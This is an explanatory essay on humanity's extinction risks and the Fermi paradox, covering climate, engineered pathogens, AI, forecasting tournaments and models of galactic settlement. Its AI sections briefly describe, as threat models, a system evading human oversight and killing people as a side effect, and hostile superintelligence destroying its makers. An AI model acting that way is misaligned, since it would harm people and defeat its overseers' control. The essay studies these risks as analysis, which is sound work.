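The carbon dioxide level was about 284 parts per million before industrialisation and is about 430 now. The warming estimates assume that each doubling of carbon dioxide has the same effect, which may not hold in a much hotter climate. Warming could reach 6°C if emissions stay high for a long time or the climate proves unusually sensitive. A couple of past mass extinctions came with temperature changes of about 10°C, so warming on that scale would be catastrophic for other species as well. But even at 12°C of warming, some cooler regions would probably remain habitable, and human extinction would require everyone there to die too.

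Losing the oceans would mean extinction, but 42°C of warming would take more than ten doublings of carbon dioxide, at 4°C per doubling. The gas would then make up well over a tenth of the atmosphere, far more than people could produce by burning the available fossil fuels.

Collapse is harder to rule out. Harvests could fail in several major farming regions at once, and shortages or mass migration could contribute to a war between nuclear states. Nobody can reliably calculate the chance of this. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at 1 in 1,000. That rate should not be applied to every century for thousands of years, because the danger from new emissions ends when people stop burning fossil fuels, although the warming from past emissions will last much longer.

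## Engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence as causes of extinction

Climate change takes decades to cause its worst damage, but an engineered pathogen or a hostile artificial intelligence (AI) could spread around the world much faster. Unlike nuclear weapons, both can copy themselves, and causing a catastrophe with them may take fewer people and resources.

The number of warheads limits the damage from a nuclear war. A pathogen multiplies in the people it infects, so a small release could do as much harm as a large one. If cases kept doubling, 33 doublings would take an outbreak from one person to the whole world. Real outbreaks slow well before that because people become immune or avoid one another. Software can also copy itself and needs only computers to run on.

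Nuclear weapons require scarce material, but according to a 2014 book that Clancy cites, the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research. The necessary skills can spread more easily than uranium, and AI may help to spread them, though nobody knows how far written advice can replace laboratory experience. If enough people acquired the skills, the world would resemble the model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, in which many specialists each have a small chance of ending civilisation. The most capable AI systems are themselves hard to build, because few companies can afford the data centres that train them, but a finished system is cheap to copy.

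### Could a disease kill everyone?

Disease alone rarely wipes out a species. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that infection contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, by one estimate, but millions survived.

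To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone, including people on remote islands, and kill almost all of them or leave them infertile before anyone found a way to stop it. If a disease infected all eight billion people and killed 99.99% of them, 800,000 would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could cause extinction by itself.

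Biotechnology could let people create pathogens more dangerous than natural ones, and a few people might want to use them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with near-apocalyptic beliefs, tried to make a biological weapon in the 1990s and carried out deadly attacks with a nerve agent. Its biological attacks failed, which fits the view that a lack of skill has been the main obstacle to such attacks.

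Collapse is more plausible than extinction. A severe pandemic could keep so many people from work that supplies of food, water and power failed, leaving survivors less able to cope with another disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think pathogens are most likely to cause extinction in combination with other dangers. They cite a 2017 study that called the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low" but did not rule it out.

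In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. They warned that natural predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop such bacteria. If the bacteria spread through whole ecosystems, they could reach people whose isolation would protect them from an ordinary epidemic.

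### Forecasts for engineered pandemics

Clancy considers the best available forecasts to be those from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half of the about 170 participants were "superforecasters", who had a record of predicting short-term events well, and half were experts on particular risks. They made individual forecasts, debated them within their own group and then with the other group, and revised them. The table shows each group's median answers about an engineered pathogen.

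| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10% |
| Kills more than 10% of people within five years | 0.85% | 4% |
| Causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The groups' estimates differ by a factor of less than three for the smallest of these disasters, but by a factor of 100 for extinction. So they disagree mainly about how bad the worst pandemic could be. The tournament counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction, so some people could still be alive.

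Clancy converted the last row into yearly rates. He assumed that nobody could cause extinction this way until about 2037 or 2038, and spread the risk over the rest of the century. He also raised the experts' figure somewhat, to allow for the chance that AI or something else transforms the world first. The resulting extinction risk is 0.00016% a year (1 in 625,000) based on the superforecasters' estimates and 0.023% (1 in 4,375) based on the experts', which is about 140 times as high.

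The next table shows what would happen if each rate stayed constant and there were no other dangers.

| Time | Chance of surviving at the superforecasters' rate | At the experts' rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.98% | 98% |
| 1,000 years | 99.8% | 80% |
| 10,000 years | 98% | 10% |
| 100,000 years | 85% | 1 in 8.5 billion |

Both groups would expect humanity to survive engineered pathogens over a century. Over 100,000 years, survival is likely at the lower rate, which gives a median survival time of about 430,000 years, but practically impossible at the higher rate, which gives a median of about 3,000. Even the lower rate is above 1 in 870,000 a year, the probable upper limit for natural extinction based on the record of the genus *Homo*. By either group's forecast, engineered pathogens would therefore be more likely to cause extinction than all natural hazards together.

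Nobody in the tournament predicted that the risk would stay constant for so long. Both groups' answers imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic will fall after 2050. If the experts' rate lasted for 200 years and the danger then disappeared, about 95% of civilisations would survive it. Long-run estimates therefore depend as much on how long the danger lasts as on which group is right about its current size.

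#### Which group is more believable?

Clancy thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. If the forecast extinction rates stayed constant, those odds would give humanity about a 64% chance of lasting 100,000 years. Almost all of that 64% comes from the possibility that the superforecasters are right.

He gives three reasons. First, the participants who best predicted other people's answers, and so perhaps understood the opposing arguments best, tended to give lower estimates. Among the experts, the most accurate fifth put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1.1%, compared with 32% for the least accurate fifth.

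Second, people who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of a natural catastrophe such as an asteroid impact, although AI has no effect on asteroids. This suggests that they are pessimistic in general, and pessimists may be more likely to become experts on catastrophes. Third, when researchers asked experts to forecast biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, the experts' median estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but only one took place.

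These reasons are suggestive, but a record of predicting small attacks is weak evidence about extinction. Only 14 of the tournament's experts specialised in biosecurity, so another group could easily have produced a different median.

Later results give the superforecasters less support. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that they had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, compared with the experts' 24.6%. If AI makes dangerous biology easier, underestimating AI progress could also mean underestimating the risk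 from pathogens.

### Forecasts for artificial intelligence

Both groups in the tournament thought AI was more likely than an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. According to Longterm Wiki, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Spread evenly over the years from 2022, these are about 0.04% and 0.005% a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of eight, much less than the groups' estimates for pathogens.

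ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe. People could use it to fight more destructive wars. It could speed up dangerous research, including in biology, before anyone knew how to control the results. Or people could lose control of a system that plans better than they do. This last is the most direct route to extinction. Even without being hostile, a system with the wrong goal might evade human oversight and alter the environment on a huge scale, killing people as a side effect.

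AI has advanced rapidly since the tournament. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. But success at these tasks does not show that AI could kill everyone or survive without us, because it still depends on power stations, chip factories and people to run them.

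Many AI researchers take the danger seriously. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 researchers in which 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or an equally bad outcome. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The request shows concern about the pace of progress but doesn't estimate the risk of extinction.

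Other researchers consider extinction highly unlikely or have more pressing worries. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let researchers answer in their own words. The concerns in their thousands of answers were mostly about immediate social problems. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance when asked and still worry more about something else. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination and threats to privacy and workers' rights. Their objection is about priorities, so it could be right even if the risk of extinction were high.

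### Garrett's argument that AI arrives too early

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI ends most civilisations before they can settle other planets. He assumes that every technological civilisation develops AI early. Rival groups then use it as a weapon, and its speed could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. A civilisation that avoids this may later build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than its makers, which might have no reason to keep them alive.

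Self-sustaining settlements on several planets would make a civilisation safer. If AI destroyed one, the others could learn from the disaster. Settlements could also test new systems in isolation. But AI is mostly software and can improve very quickly, while settlers need a lot of energy and have to stay healthy in space. Garrett therefore expects superintelligence within decades and a self-sustaining settlement only after many decades or even centuries.

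He concludes that L, the average time a civilisation stays detectable, is about 100 to 200 years. For the Drake equation he takes the product of the three astronomical terms as 0.1 and, optimistically, the product of the three terms for life, intelligence and technology as another 0.1. This gives

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

so only one or two civilisations would be detectable in the galaxy at any time.

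Garrett points out that this fits the failure of searches to find anyone, but many other values of L would fit too. If L were 10,000 years, there would be about 100 civilisations, spread so thinly that searches would probably have missed them all. Garrett also mentions that biologists suggest much lower odds for life and intelligence. If the product of those three terms were one in a million instead of 0.1, even an L of a million years would give an average of only 0.1 civilisations. The failed searches therefore can't confirm that L is short, and the estimate of 100 to 200 years comes from Garrett's assumptions about the order in which technologies arrive.

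Distance would also protect settlers better from a pathogen than from an AI. A colony can turn away visitors who might carry a pathogen, but a superintelligence could send its own spacecraft or spread through communication links. A superintelligence might therefore be a shared hazard, one that can wipe out all of a civilisation's settlements at once.

### Why the machines should be visible

An AI that replaced its makers could spread through space itself. In *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, Gregory Lewis (2015) develops this objection from Hanson's observation that a hostile superintelligence should be visible. An expanding AI would have got past the Great Filter, even if it had killed everyone who built it. We should either see such AIs or already have been destroyed by one.

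This is a serious problem because so many civilisations could have arisen. At Garrett's rate of one per century, there would have been 10 million in the past billion years. If AI replaced them all, each AI's chance of expanding would have to be below about 1 in 14 million for there to be at least an even chance that none expanded.

Garrett says that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. His explanation therefore works only if the machines usually die out too, or stay where they are. They might die out if they helped to start a war or create a pathogen that killed their makers before the machines could maintain their own power supply and hardware.

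It is harder to explain why none of the surviving machines would spread across the galaxy. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio as saying that posthuman evolution "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", because natural selection would no longer drive it. The essay rejects this explanation, preferring the view that humanity is the first species in the galaxy to get this far. An AI that killed its makers to obtain resources would have the same reason to seek more resources elsewhere. An AI that killed them by accident might not, but a single expansionist AI could still fill the galaxy.

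*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) suggests that machines never become conscious, so they remain tools and do not colonise the galaxy, while civilisations die out as their populations shrink. But a machine would not have to be conscious to travel and copy itself, any more than a bacterium does.

Lewis's objection gives anyone who thinks AI takeover is the main danger ahead of us a reason to believe that few civilisations reach our stage. It does not show that AI is safe. If intelligent life hardly ever arises, the sky would look empty even if AI destroyed nine in ten of the civilisations that build it.

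The distinction between a species and a civilisation also matters. Baum and colleagues define human civilisation to include machines that people built and that would continue it. By that definition, an AI could kill every human being and still leave a civilisation that lasted longer, and was easier to detect, than ours would have been.

### Ivliev's threshold for AI in space

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev accepts that AI may destroy many civilisations but puts the decisive threshold later than Garrett does. A civilisation crosses it when AI can run, repair and extend industry in space with little help from living beings, and can launch probes to other stars. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from this. In June 2026, SpaceX presented a satellite designed as an orbiting data centre, but no existing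 system can maintain itself in space without supplies from Earth.

After the threshold, expansion would take little energy. A 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 45 trillion joules of kinetic energy, roughly what humanity uses in two seconds. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems that Ivliev counts within 100 light years. If the probes made a few copies of themselves from local materials, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. These estimates leave out the energy wasted at launch and the difficulty of slowing down on arrival, and nobody knows how to build a 10 kg probe that could start a factory.

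The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that rational AI would make civilisations less likely to expand, because it would reject projects driven by prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that such an AI might still approve of sending probes to other stars with a backup of the civilisation's knowledge and genetic information, in case a disaster destroyed its home. A backup would be worthwhile whenever the expected loss it prevented was greater than its cost, so a very cheap one could be justified even if disaster were unlikely. The argument assumes that the probes would work without creating new dangers, and that somebody cared about the distant future.

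If Ivliev is right about the timing, Garrett's lifetimes are too long to explain the silence. An average lifetime of 100 to 200 years corresponds to a constant hazard of 0.5% to 1% a year. At those rates, between 14% and 78% of civilisations would survive the 50 to 200 years needed to reach the threshold. For only one in a million to reach it, the hazard would have to be about 7% a year for 200 years, or 28% a year for 50 years. All the forecasts of extinction from AI mentioned here are far lower.

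Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation crossed the threshold near enough to reach us, since we have found no probes. But a small, inactive probe on the Moon or an asteroid would be very hard to notice, and searches for such objects have hardly begun. A thorough search that found nothing would support his conclusion much better than the lack of giant structures around other stars, because quiet probes would not build such structures.

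## From survival odds to the chance of settling the galaxy

To settle the galaxy, a civilisation must survive until it has self-sustaining settlements, which could carry on if the home world were lost. It must also be able to travel between stars, some of its members must choose to go, and their settlements must take hold. The overall chance is

survive × able to travel × choose to go × settlements take hold

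where each probability assumes that the civilisation has passed the earlier steps. If the chance of surviving were 82% and each of the other chances were 50%, about 10% of civilisations would settle the galaxy. With a 2% chance of surviving, only about 0.2% would. The 50% figures are placeholders, because nobody has data on those steps.

### Surviving until settlements can support themselves

Suppose a civilisation needs 200 years to get from its first dangerous technology to self-sustaining settlements. Its chance of lasting that long is 82% at a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, and 2% at a constant hazard of 2% a year. Alfano gives this range of hazards for nuclear war between states that keep their weapons on high alert.

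| Hazard per year | Chance of lasting 50 years | 200 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| 2% | 37% | 2% | 1 in 22,000 |

The 200 years is a guess. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) suggests a civilisation could go from gaining dangerous technologies to launching its probes in a few decades, whereas Garrett allows centuries for a self-sustaining settlement. Humanity has already lasted 81 years since the first nuclear test. If it needs the full 200, its chance of surviving the remaining 119 is 89% at an annual risk of 0.1% and 9% at an annual risk of 2%. These chances are higher if the risk falls over time.

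In these figures, every disaster ends the civilisation. If only one disaster in ten did so and the rest caused no delay, a civilisation with a 2% chance of disaster each year would have a 67% chance of lasting 200 years, up from 2%. If the other nine in ten instead sent it back to the start of the 200 years, its chance of ever completing them would be about 16%.

A civilisation that always recovered would eventually settle the galaxy. If each recovery took 200 years, it would take about 13,000 years on average to get a long enough run without a disaster. That is short compared with the time needed to cross the galaxy, so repeated collapse would not prevent settlement unless one collapse was permanent.

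### Travelling, choosing to go and taking hold

Nobody has sent a spacecraft to another star, but Armstrong and Sandberg argue that it is possible. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself, much as an acorn grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Solar collectors built from Mercury's material would power the launches. In about six hours, the collectors could gather enough energy to send two fusion-powered probes to each of 760 million galaxies.

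Gathering the energy for the same launch would take 11,400 years if the machine weighed 500 tonnes, like a more conventional design from 1980. The low energy requirement therefore depends on a tiny self-copying machine that nobody knows how to build. Settling one galaxy would be much easier than reaching others, because slower probes would be enough.

Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) find in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* that even ships travelling at 30 kilometres per second, a typical speed for today's interplanetary probes, could settle the galaxy within its lifetime. At that speed, a journey of 10 light years would take about 100,000 years, and the crew or machinery would have to last that long. Beckstead (2014) also lists high costs, delayed returns and political resistance among the obstacles, but leans towards thinking that interstellar settlement will eventually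 be possible.

Armstrong and Sandberg give several reasons why a civilisation might settle space. Some groups would want to do it for its own sake, and others to escape their rulers. A government might send probes ahead to stop such groups getting away, or to claim resources before another civilisation did. It might also want a refuge from disasters. As energy became cheaper, smaller groups could afford to leave on their own. These reasons make it plausible that somebody would go, but they don't give a probability.

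Settlers also need somewhere suitable to live. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use the term "Aurora effect", after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson, for the possibility that a planet is habitable but settlers can't live there, perhaps because its native life is incompatible with theirs. Machines that need only an asteroid and starlight would have far more places to settle.

A settlement may also be more vulnerable than its home world. One commenter on Rendall's essay doubts that people could live on another planet without technology at least as good as ours. If the commenter is right, a collapse that left survivors on Earth could kill everyone in a colony that depended on machines for air.

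### How long it takes to cross the galaxy

The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in about a million years. *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) gives this as the shortest time at that speed if a civilisation sends many ships. One ship wandering at random from star to star would need about 100 billion years to visit a tenth of the galaxy's stars.

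Most published models fall between these extremes. Hart and the physicist Frank Tipler each calculated a crossing time of about 650,000 years. In a 1978 model by Jones, only worlds with large populations sent out more ships, and the frontier advanced at 6% of the ships' speed. Newman and Sagan assumed much slower population growth and found that filling the galaxy could take longer than the galaxy has existed. Armstrong and Sandberg cite the same work for a range of 50 million to one billion years. They expect their own method to be faster because it would send probes directly to nearly every star within two or three generations of copying.

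| How settlement spreads | Time to cross or fill the galaxy |
|---|---|
| Many ships travel at a tenth of light speed with no long stops | 1 million years |
| The same ships, with a frontier that moves at 6% of their speed | 17 million years |
| Relatively slow spread by starship | 50 million to 1 billion years |
| Slow or short-range ships, helped by the movement of stars | Up to 300 million years |

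The figure of 300 million years comes from Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues. Stars drift past one another at around 30 kilometres per second, so a settled system eventually comes within range of a new one. If stars stood still, settlement could stall wherever suitable systems were too far apart. With ships that can travel 10 light years, about 38% of stars would then have to be suitable for settlers to spread freely. The fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres per second and would carry settlements across the galaxy in 300 million years, however slow the ships were.

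The number of settlements has to double only about 37 times to go from one to 100 billion and fill in the space behind the frontier. The galaxy is old enough for this unless each doubling takes more than 270 million years.

These crossing times assume that settlements last. If 4% of stars are suitable and ships have a range of 10 light years, it takes about 320,000 years on average for a new suitable star to drift within range of a settlement. A settlement that dies out before then may leave no successor.

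A civilisation on a single planet would struggle to last that long. For at least even odds of surviving a million years, the hazard has to be below about 7 in 10 million a year. The record of the genus *Homo* gives an upper limit for natural extinction of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 11 in 10 million. At that rate, a civilisation that never endangered itself would have only a 32% chance of lasting a million years. But the civilisation on the home planet doesn't have to survive the whole crossing if its settlements can continue without it.

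### Founding new settlements faster than old ones die

Suppose each settlement founds new ones at a rate b and dies at a rate d, independently of the others. Let q be the chance that a settlement and all its descendants eventually die out. The next thing to happen to the settlement is either its death, with probability d/(b + d), or the founding of another, with probability b/(b + d). If it founds another, both settlements and all their descendants have to die out, and the chance of that is q × q. So

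q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

If b is greater than d, then q = d/b. Otherwise, q is 1 and everyone eventually dies out.

With one founding per 2,000 years and one death per 10,000 years, q is 2,000/10,000, or 20%, which leaves an 80% chance that the settlements continue indefinitely. A single planet with the same hazard would have practically no chance of lasting a million years, so settlement greatly improves the odds even though it makes no individual world safer.

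| Average time between foundings by one settlement | Chance of dying out, starting with one settlement | Starting with three |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years or more | Certain | Certain |
| 8,000 years | 80% | 51% |
| 5,000 years | 50% | 13% |
| 2,000 years | 20% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 years | 10% | 0.1% |

Most of the danger comes early. In the 2,000-year example, more than 98% of extinctions happen within the first 10,000 years, while settlements are still few. A civilisation that quickly established several would be much safer than one that relied on a single colony.

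All these rates are assumptions, and b counts only settlements that take hold. If ships left every 2,000 years but four out of five attempts failed, one would succeed every 10,000 years on average, and extinction would be certain. Early colonies might also be fragile or depend on supplies from home, which would make the first few thousand years more dangerous than in the model.

Growth would also slow as nearby systems filled up. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculate the share of suitable systems that would be occupied in the long run as

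1 − (time needed to found a settlement)/(average lifetime of a settlement)

With 2,000 and 10,000 years, the figure is again 80%. Here, a settlement counts as dead once it can no longer send ships, even if people still live there, so a lasting loss of interest has the same effect as extinction.

The formula does not account for suitable stars being closer together in some places than others. In one simulation, settlements lasted 125,000 years on average but needed 210,000 years to found another, so they should all have died out. Many survived in clusters, because neighbours could resettle one another's worlds. Clustering helps a civilisation survive, but it may leave most of the galaxy empty.

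### Dangers that reach every settlement

The founding-and-dying model assumes that settlements fail independently. Adding settlements gives no protection against a shared hazard. If one strikes at a constant rate c, the chance of surviving to time t, once the dangerous early period is over, is about

(1 − d/b) × exp(−c × t)

The table uses the 80% from the example above.

| Shared hazard per year | Alive after 1 million years | After 10 million years | After 300 million years |
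|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 in a billion | 80% | 79% | 59% |
| 1 in 100 million | 79% | 72% | 4% |
| 1 in a million | 29% | 1 in 28,000 | Practically nil |

If a hazard that would destroy all of a civilisation's settlements has a one-in-a-million chance of striking each year, the civilisation has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting ten million years. It could cross the galaxy before the hazard struck, but almost certainly only by expanding quickly.

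Few natural dangers are shared in this sense. An asteroid or supervolcano affects one planet. An exploding star or gamma-ray burst could affect every settlement in its neighbourhood, but not the whole galaxy. Vacuum decay could destroy every settlement, but Tegmark and Bostrom's upper limit of one natural event per 1.1 billion years implies at least a 76% chance of escaping it for 300 million years.

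Human-made dangers are harder to classify. Rendall quotes Ord's view that disease, war and tyranny are somewhat more likely to affect one planet if they affect another, and that a hostile AI would probably affect them all. Rendall doubts that an AI could reach everyone by sending messages, because some settlers would leave to get away from other people and might refuse all contact. A commenter replied that an AI could send killer probes, and that an ordinary spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Isolation is therefore poor protection within one solar system, although an attack across interstellar distances would be slower and might give defenders more warning.

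Only a danger that kills nearly everyone counts as shared. If a war destroyed 990 of a civilisation's 1,000 settlements, the chance that the remaining ten lines all died out would be only about 1 in 10 million at the rates in the example. This supports Rendall's argument that a small isolated minority could be enough for long-term survival.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* treats each planet as a separate civilisation for a similar reason. It also suggests that people might behave differently after seeing a civilisation on another planet destroy itself. However, machines could be more vulnerable than people if they all ran similar software and one malicious program could spread among them.

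Some shared dangers could become more likely as a civilisation spreads. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) argues that if any settlement could release a galaxy-destroying technology, somebody almost certainly would eventually. Possible examples include self-replicating machines, artificially triggered vacuum decay and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

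Suppose each settlement had a one in a trillion chance of causing such a disaster each year. With 100,000 settlements, the total hazard would be 1 in 10 million a year, and the median time to a disaster would be about 7 million years. With ten billion settlements, the hazard would be 1% a year and the median time 69 years. The arithmetic is the same as in Sotos's model, with settlements in place of skilled individuals.

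A reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objects that settlers could defend themselves against self-replicating machines, and that most of the other disasters depend on doubtful physics. If no technology can destroy a galaxy, more settlements only make a civilisation safer. If there is an even chance that no technology can, and otherwise all settlements share a one-in-a-million risk each year, the chance of lasting ten million years is about 40%, nearly all of it from the possibility that no such hazard exists.

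### Deudney's case against expansion

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks expansion into space would make human extinction more likely. In his book *Dark Skies* (2020), he calls extinction caused by this expansion "astrocide". In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), he compares a settled solar system to a group of islands with no common government. States in that position have often fought on Earth, and he expects separate worlds to do the same. He thinks the technology needed to spread people across the solar system could do far more damage than nuclear weapons. Earth would then have to unite and build huge weapons in space to defend itself, probably under a very powerful central government.

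The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, a reply to the book, examines six dangers that Deudney identifies:

- wars between worlds;
- asteroids that people steer towards Earth;
- weaker arms-control treaties;
- a totalitarian world government;
- settlers who become new species and turn on humanity;
- unforeseen dangers from the many new groups that would be developing technology.

Deudney also worries that distant colonies could build a hostile AI and that no one on Earth could stop them, according to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* draws on his work and also concludes that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely.

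The Space Review argues that asteroids make poor weapons. Their orbits are predictable, so a particular target may be out of reach for centuries. An attacker would have to change an asteroid's course years or decades in advance and aim it very precisely. Astronomers could notice the change, and defenders would need only a small push to make the asteroid miss. Nuclear weapons are easier to hide and aim. This objection weakens several of Deudney's other arguments, which depend on asteroids threatening Earth, but the danger of nuclear war between worlds remains.

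The Space Review's main objection is that Deudney doesn't compare the risks of expanding with those of staying on Earth. If a nuclear war or asteroid impact killed everyone on Earth, independent settlements elsewhere could survive and later repopulate the planet. That argument is strong once such settlements exist, but until then expansion could bring new weapons and rivalries without providing a refuge, so the early stages may be the most dangerous.

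Distance also matters. Deudney describes the solar system as "like the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Rendall answers that islands are safe from one another if weapons take too long to arrive, and that distant worlds would have little to fight about. Deudney accepts that energy weapons could not strike almost instantly in the outer solar system or beyond. His argument is therefore strongest for settlements around Earth and Mars and much weaker for those around other stars.

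*Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (Milligan, 2024) rejects the idea that space leads to either utopia or doom. It treats steering asteroids as a new version of the familiar problem that useful technology can serve as a weapon, and argues that every available future carries serious risk. A reviewer in The New Atlantis finds Deudney's individual arguments strong, but says that together they make almost any choice look unacceptable.

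Deudney argues that humanity should stay on Earth for at least a few centuries. Whether waiting is safer depends on how much danger expansion would add. Suppose that other hazards total 0.1% a year, that building self-sustaining settlements takes 200 years, and that a 300-year delay would make expansion harmless. Facing the other hazards for 300 more years would lower the odds of survival as much as an extra hazard of 0.15% a year while the settlements were being built, so waiting would be safer only if expansion added more than that. If other hazards were 2% a year, expansion would have to add more than 3% a year for waiting to be safer. Deudney doesn't estimate the added danger, and The Space Review criticises him for not quantifying any of his claims.

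## What an empty sky says about survival

Settling the galaxy would probably take between a million and a billion years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. If technological civilisations often arise and usually last, one of them should have settled it long ago. Astronomers have found no sign of this, and they have detected no signals from other civilisations. Whether this is a warning about our own survival depends on how many civilisations there have been and on which of the two observations we use.

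### The Great Filter

Hanson made the argument in five steps:

1. Life spreads into any place where it can live. Once a civilisation could settle other stars, some of its members would probably go, and their descendants would fill the galaxy.
2. Settlers on that scale would visibly change the places they used, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors.
3. Nothing we can see looks changed in this way, although the visible universe contains about a billion trillion stars.
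4. At least one step between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads must therefore be extremely unlikely.
5. That step may be one our ancestors have already taken, or one we still face.

Hanson lists nine stages: a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular organisms, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and expansion into space. Biologists have plausible accounts of why the early steps were not very difficult, and technological optimists have one of how our descendants could spread. Hanson concludes that at least one of these accounts is wrong.

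He gives humanity a better than 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to spread within the next million years. If every civilisation that reached our stage had exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance, the probability that none of them spread would be at least 50% only if there had been about 700 or fewer.

Self-destruction could account for only part of such a large filter. Hanson considers it possible, though unlikely, that war or ecological disaster destroys all but one in a million civilisations at our stage. That would reduce a billion trillion candidates to a thousand trillion, and the rest of the filter would still have to account for those. He expects most of the filter to lie in the evolution of life and intelligence.

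Having most of the filter in the past would not make us safe. In one of Hanson's illustrations, 1% of stars are suitable and nine biological steps take 30 billion years each on average. This puts nearly all of the filter in the past, but 99% of civilisations like ours still destroy themselves or permanently ban settlement.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hopes that space probes find Mars completely lifeless. If life had started independently on two planets of the same star, it would probably arise easily, and would have arisen on millions of other planets in the galaxy. The unlikely step that explains the empty sky would then have to come later, and it would be more likely to lie ahead of us.

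The table shows how this works with made-up starting odds. It assumes that a single step accounts for the whole filter.

| Evidence from Mars | Filter at the origin of life | Between microbes and animals | Between animals and us | Ahead of us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Independent microbes | 0% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Independent animal fossils | 0% | 0% | 33% | 67% |

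A lifeless Mars would be good news, but weaker evidence, because Mars might have stayed lifeless even if life starts easily on better planets. If Mars would have had a 50% chance of developing life in a universe where life starts easily, a thorough search that found none would lower the figure in the last column from 20% to 13%. Finding microbes would matter much less if they were related to life on Earth, since meteorites could have carried them from one planet to the other.

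A filter ahead of us could keep us from settling space without killing us. Hanson points out that travel between stars may be effectively impossible, in which case we would have a good chance of surviving but little chance of leaving the solar system. It would then be wrong to infer, as Bostrom does, that a future filter means we should expect to die out before we can settle space. If such a barrier made up half of the future filter, finding microbes that arose independently on Mars would raise the chance of a deadly filter from 10% to 20%, rather than from 20% to 40%.

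Few disasters could act as a filter. A collapse followed by recovery only delays settlement, and some civilisations would escape asteroids and supervolcanoes by luck. Bostrom thinks the most likely filter is a technology that almost every civilisation discovers and that almost always destroys its discoverers. A hostile AI would act as a filter only if it also failed to spread.

### Rahvar and Rouhani's limit on lifetimes

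Rahvar and Rouhani try to turn the silence into a number. They use a short version of the Drake equation:

N = habitable planets × f × L / 5 billion years

N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy at one time, f is the share of habitable planets that ever produce one, and L is their average lifetime. Five billion years is roughly how long a planet like Earth can support life. They take a million habitable planets and, as the most optimistic case, assume that every one of them produces a single civilisation, so that f is 1. Then

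N = 1,000,000 × 1 × L / 5,000,000,000 = L / 5,000

If we are the only civilisation in the galaxy now, N should be at most about 1, so L should be at most about 5,000 years.

The limit depends heavily on the other two inputs. In a critical article about the study, Big Think (2026) points out that a lower f allows much longer lifetimes. It puts the number of potentially habitable planets in the galaxy at between 300 million and 10 billion.

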